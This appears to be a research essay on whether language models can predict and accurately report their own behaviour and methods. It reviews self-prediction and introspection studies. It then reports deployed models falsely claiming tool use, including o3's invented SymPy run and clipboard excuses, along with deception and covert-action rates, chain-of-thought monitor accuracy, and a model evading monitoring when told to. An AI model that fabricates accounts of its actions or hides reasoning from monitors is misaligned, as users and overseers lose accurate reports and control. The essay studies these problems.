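A user may want to know how often a model uses a calculator in general, rather than whether it will use one for a particular problem such as 47 × 86. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models' forecasts of their own rates of behaviour, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. The nine evaluations covered behaviour such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, cheating on a task and breaking company policy while using tools.

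Each evaluation measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. A forecast scored well if it ranked the conditions correctly, with a correlation of 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance.

| Information given | The model about itself | Comparison forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
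| The model's measured record | +0.19 | +0.28 from an outside analyst |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.35 from other models' forecasts about themselves |

The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which received the same record and the name of the model it was predicting. Its lead varied by test. On a test of lying under pressure, the analyst scored 0.66 and the models 0.21. They were about level on giving in to pressure from the user, and the models did better on one evaluation built from τ²-Bench conversations. The analyst may also have been better at reading records than some of the smaller models. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted themselves from their own records no better than they predicted other models from theirs. This is stronger evidence against privileged access, because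 the same models made both sets of predictions.

The last row of the table needs similar caution because it uses an average of several models' forecasts, and averages are often more accurate than single forecasts. It is fairer to compare how well a model's answers fitted its own behaviour (0.27) with how well they fitted other models' behaviour (0.25).

Asking about "you" changed the answers in one way. Given only a description of the situation, the models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on evaluations where a high rate would be harmful. The models seem to have a general idea of how AI assistants behave and a tendency to describe themselves more favourably.

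Behavior often varied in ways specific to each model, so self-knowledge could have helped with prediction. On capability tests, though, models struggled with the same subjects, and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to one model. That share reached 97% on evaluations of policy violations by agents. Those tasks are long, and the models were shown only the start of each one, so they may have failed to predict their own behavior because they couldn't foresee how the conversation would go.

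### Why the results differ

| Study | What the test compares | Training in prediction | Did the model do better on itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Forecasts of a short answer by the model and a very different model | Yes | Yes |
| Song and colleagues, on grammar | Stated preferences and the probabilities of the same or similar models | No | No |
| Song and colleagues, on temperature | Judgments by the writer and another reader of the sentence | No | No |
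| Mayne and colleagues | Explanations by the model and by others that agreed with it | No | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Forecasts of the effect of an edit by the model and a model of similar size | Yes | No |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Forecasts of rates by the model, an analyst and other models | Not in the main tests | No |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the models had to predict. A network can compute the first word of its answer while it processes the forecasting question. It can't compute a whole story this way, and no single forward pass contains the rate at which it gives in to users over hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar make the same distinction, suggesting that training can connect a model's report to something the network computes for a particular prompt, but that for a general habit it can only teach the model a fact about itself.

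The choice of comparison model also affects the result. A self-prediction advantage over a very different model is easy to find but hard to interpret, while an advantage over a nearly identical one is hard to find even if the model can simulate itself. Karvonen and colleagues used two models of about the same size from different companies, and many of Binder and colleagues' pairs were also unrelated, so similarity between models is unlikely to explain why only one of the studies found an advantage.

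Training can reveal an ability a model already has. Binder and colleagues' untrained models refused about half of the forecasting questions, so a poor score without training may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the task. But training also changes the model. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the behaviour also shifted, so some of the forecasts described the model as it had been before training.

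Researchers also disagree about what counts as an advantage. Song and colleagues' definition in the temperature paper requires a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. An outsider with access to Llama could give it "Near the summits of Mount" and look at the second letter of its answer, which takes no more computation than asking it to forecast that letter. Taken literally, the definition excludes Binder and colleagues' result, although Song and colleagues cite that result as evidence of privileged access.

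### Simulation and monitoring

Even a clear advantage in self-prediction wouldn't show that a model monitors what it is doing, because the model is predicting its behavior in a hypothetical case, not carrying out the task. Self-simulation could explain the advantage, so Singh and colleagues count Binder and colleagues' result as privileged access but not as second-order computation.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments that seemed to test the model's current state more directly. In one, models learned to predict whether their internal states favoured a fact they knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to make the same prediction from the network's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers were at least as accurate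 as the models, without access to the later layers or the rest of the prompt. The models may therefore have been relying on something as simple as how well known the names are.

Models in Lindsey's experiment with injected thoughts might only have been noticing something unusual. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials that left the hidden states unchanged and used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the injection from the manipulated prompt. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models from Lindsey's experiment, which may do better.

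Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give another reason to be cautious about such reports. They altered a model's hidden states at one of nine sentences and asked the model to identify the sentence. The fully trained base version of OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time under the most favourable conditions. But a linear probe was right 99.1% of the time, and it did better than chance even on a model with random weights. The alteration leaves an obvious trace, so a model can report it without any general ability to inspect its own computation. Early in training, the model was still guessing, although the probe was already right 98.3% of the time.

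Singh and colleagues would want evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the network. For tool choice, this might be a set of attention heads whose removal ruins the model's predictions of its tool calls without changing the calls themselves. These heads might only turn a simulated tool call into the word "yes", so researchers would also have to find out what information they carry.

### What this means for choices of method

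None of these studies was designed to test whether a model can predict which of two methods it will choose. Some of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations involve tools, but they measure whether an agent misbehaves, not which method it chooses for a task. Karvonen and colleagues included some transcripts with tool calls, but they covered a much wider range of behaviour. The studies of grammar, temperature and medical judgments are relevant to choices of method only by analogy. The game in which models could pass questions to a teammate is closer to a choice of method, because delegating a question is one way of handling it.

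The analogy fits best when a response begins with a tool call. Like the second letter of "Fuji", the call depends on what the network would write first, so a trained model might well predict it better than an outsider could. A method that becomes clear only after several lines of working is more like the plot of a story. If a user asks how often a model checks its sums with a calculator, Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that the model's answer will mostly describe AI assistants in general.

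A more direct test would use examples that fit two rules equally well. Suppose a model learns that 0 becomes 0 and 2 becomes 4, then has to say what 5 becomes. Doubling gives 10 and squaring gives 25. Researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation which rule it would follow, and ask a second model, trained on the first model's earlier choices, to predict the same thing. If nearly all models double the number, "doubling" will be a good forecast for any of them, so the test would need cases on which models disagree. Even then, a correct forecast would identify only the rule that fits the model's answer, not how the network reached it.

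## Deployed systems that misreport the tools they used

Users usually ask an assistant what it has just done, not what it would do in some other case. If it answers "I ran a Python program", someone can check the claim without examining the network, because either the model made a tool call and outside software ran the program, or no program ran.

### A prime number without a program

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the research lab Transluce tested an early version. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson et al., 2025) reports that o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. In 71 of more than 1,000 conversations, some written by people and others by AI agents looking for strange behaviour, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop of its own. The agents were trying to provoke such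 claims, so the rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would have seen them.

In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number:

1. o3 supplied a large number. When the user questioned it, o3 claimed overwhelming statistical evidence that the number was prime.
2. When the user pressed further, o3 said that it had checked the number with SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. It showed the program's supposed output, including how long the check had taken.
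3. The number turned out to be divisible by 3. o3 blamed a mistake in typing it out.
4. o3 insisted that its program had found a real prime, which a clipboard glitch had replaced with the wrong number.
5. The user couldn't have the real prime, because o3 had already closed the Python session.

Each excuse fits what o3 had said before, and a programmer who had really used SymPy might well have blamed the clipboard. So o3 could have produced these excuses without a plan to deceive that lasted the whole conversation.

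The transcript shows that no program ran, but not how o3 produced the number. The model may have attempted some arithmetic in its private chain of thought, which Transluce couldn't see, or it may have just written plausible digits.

### When the model can't reread its reasoning

By the later turns, o3 may not have been able to see its reasoning from earlier turns either. Chat systems commonly delete a model's private reasoning after it replies, as Baldelli and colleagues noted in their work on Hangman. Transluce suggests that the loss of this reasoning contributed to o3's false claims.

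Suppose a model privately works out 47 × 86 by adding the partial products 282 and 3760, then replies only "4042". When the user asks how it got the answer, its private reasoning has been removed, so its input contains the two questions and 4042, but not the partial products. The model has to work out its explanation from this shortened text.

A second run might have reached 4042 without any written steps. If the visible text is the same in both runs, the model is equally likely to say in each that it used partial products. Suppose it used them in 70% of such runs. Its reports then can't be right more than 70% of the time, the same kind of limit that applies to forecasts of a sampled method. If the reasoning had not been deleted, the model could read which method it had written out instead of guessing, and could be right about it every time.

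Some clues to the method may survive in the visible reply, since a careless guess might contain a typical mistake, and a model can state its method there. But if the system deleted the tool call along with the reasoning, a model that really ran Python while reasoning could face the same problem as o3, with no better grounds for claiming to have used Python even though the claim would be true.

The missing reasoning explains why o3 couldn't describe what it had done, but not why it named SymPy. Nothing in the conversation described a Python tool or contained a result from one, which was reason to doubt that any program had run. o3 could also have said that it didn't know how it had produced the number.

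### Rewards and human habits

A model may make something up because training rewarded it for doing so. If a grader checks only whether an answer looks right, a confident guess can score higher than an admission of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's safety tests, similarly notes that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts receive a high reward.

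Transluce found that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models were more likely than its GPT-series models to falsely claim they had used a code tool. This fits the reward explanation, since reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. But they are also the ones whose private reasoning the system later deletes, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The laptop claim suggests a different explanation, that o3 was imitating human writing. o3 has no laptop, but its training text includes the writing of programmers, who commonly say things like "I ran it on my laptop." Imitation could also explain why Claude described carrying a 1 that its network never carried. It accounts well for the wording of o3's claims, but it doesn't by itself explain the difference between the two series, since both learned from human text.

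o3 may also have been repeating something that was often true in its own training. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the released models use Python and web browsing while they reason. If the early version had trained with the same tools, Transluce's tests removed a tool that it was used to having. A model in the habit of reporting Python checks might go on reporting them.

These explanations are compatible. Rewards could make o3 less likely to admit ignorance, the deletion of its reasoning could leave it without a record of what it did, and human writing could be the source of the clipboard detail.

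### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would be to run the same conversation twice, keeping the earlier reasoning once and deleting it once, and ask the model each time how it got its answer. If deletion is the main cause of false claims, they should be much rarer when the reasoning is kept. Researchers would also have to read the reasoning, because a model that had made up a program's output there might repeat it more confidently when it can still access that text. They could also substitute reasoning that describes a different method and see whether the model's report changes to match.

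Researchers could test the effect of rewards by comparing versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and the same treatment of earlier reasoning. If the earlier version already makes false claims about tool use often, imitation becomes a more likely cause. If the false claims appear only after reinforcement learning, rewards are the better explanation, though a habit formed by using real tools in training would produce the same pattern. Training one copy with a code tool and another without it would help to distinguish the effect of rewards from that habit.

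Deleting earlier reasoning can't explain most of o3's failures in two OpenAI tests. In one, OpenAI asked o3 questions that required browsing, but disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes. o3 responded deceptively in 61% of cases. In the other, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, and o3 responded deceptively in 87% of cases. In both tests, the model's context contained evidence of the problem when it answered, either an error message or a question about an image that wasn't there. Deletion may still matter when a user asks about a previous turn.

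Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, ran a similar check on GPT-5. The researchers gave the model one tool to take a measurement and another to report it to an auditor, and looked for false reports. A model can normally still read a measurement it has just taken, so a missing record is unlikely to explain a false report. Apollo says the test produced particularly clear cases of deception by GPT-5.

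Across 24 test environments, Apollo found covert actions in 5.12% of cases for o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5. The rate for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 was 28.36%. Covert actions include more than false claims about tools, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-5 suggests that the later stages of training strongly affect this kind of behaviour.

### Measured rates since o3

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as no network access. Others involved broken tools or requests missing an essential part. OpenAI then tested GPT-5 in similar situations.

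OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats several of the tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The table gives the percentage of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive. All the GPT models in it are the "thinking" versions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool that fails | 61 | 11 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Coding task that can't be completed | 47 | 17 | 17.6 | 25.6 |
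| Missing image | 87 | 9 | 34.1 | 54 |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Real conversations | 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 1.6 |

The first two columns come from one card and the last two from another, and the tests may have changed in between, so small differences between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mean little. The large fall from o3 to GPT-5 shows that training can greatly reduce such false claims, at least in situations like those the training covered. It doesn't show that rewards caused o3's false claims, because rewarding honest admissions could suppress a false claim whatever its origin.

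The improvement was also uneven. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on missing images, especially when the prompt required a strict format such as a single integer. A model that follows such an instruction can't report that the image is missing. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized the instruction over declining to answer.

The coding figure for GPT-5.2 partly reflects the model's tendency to write the whole codebase from scratch when the task didn't match the code it had received. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, since the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. A higher "deception rate" therefore doesn't always mean more false reports about what the model did.

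OpenAI had another model read the chain of thought from real conversations and flag deception. The categories for GPT-5.2 include false claims about which tools ran or what they returned, along with invented citations, overconfident answers and claims to be working in the background. The 1.6% rate covers all of these, not just false claims about tools.

OpenAI tested the monitor it used for GPT-5 on a set of deceptive and honest conversations. The monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive. The second figure could be much lower in ordinary use, where deception is rare. Suppose 1% of responses are deceptive, and the monitor catches 84% of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag about 1.83% of all responses, and fewer than half of those would be deceptive.

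For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations typical of those with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. The labels include "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1. The model really does call the calculator in such cases, so a log of tool calls would confirm that it used a calculator but would not show that it did so to avoid citing sources.

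OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports rates that are higher or lower than GPT-5.4's, depending on the category. The apparent rise was in invented facts, and OpenAI thinks this rise may partly be an artefact of how it removes personal details from conversations.

OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 continue internal coding sessions, with a simulator replacing some of the tools. GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though existing work was its own. Nearly all the problems OpenAI found in this test were minor, but a mistake about authorship is close to a mistake about method. A file looks the same whoever wrote it, so a model has to check the record of the session to tell whether it made a change.

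When a replayed conversation ends with the user asking how the assistant got an earlier answer, the model that replies may not be the one that gave that answer. GPT-5.4, for example, could describe GPT-5.2's method only from the visible text, like any other reader.

### False statements and what the model had registered

OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's "internal reasoning or the actions it took". Internal reasoning here means the written chain of thought. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 wouldn't contradict a chain of thought, because Claude wrote no working before it answered 95. OpenAI's deception rates therefore cover written reasoning and actions, and provide almost no evidence about whether models describe their internal computation correctly.

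A monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch a model that privately writes "the search failed" and then reports results to the user. The monitor has less evidence when the reasoning doesn't mention the failure. OpenAI reported in an April 2026 addition to the GPT-5.2 card that the model's reasoning was somewhat less useful to monitors than GPT-5's. In one kind of test, the model wrote that it shouldn't use a hint, but its answers still shifted toward it. Some of the drop from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 could in principle come from deception that the monitor missed.

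The same caution applies even more to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model that is harder to monitor doesn't necessarily behave worse.

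Without the hidden state, none of this can establish whether o3 represented the fact that no program had run when it wrote that it had used SymPy. The claim would fit the usual meaning of a lie only if it did.

Researchers with access to a model's weights could train a linear probe to detect whether the conversation contains a real tool result, then apply it just before the model claims to have run code. They would also have to steer the model's activations along the probe's direction, because the model might not use the information the probe detects. If strengthening the "no result" signal made the model withdraw its claim, the signal could at least influence what the model reports. If the model still claimed to have run code, either the probe would have found information that the model didn't use in its report, or the steering would have missed the form the model uses.
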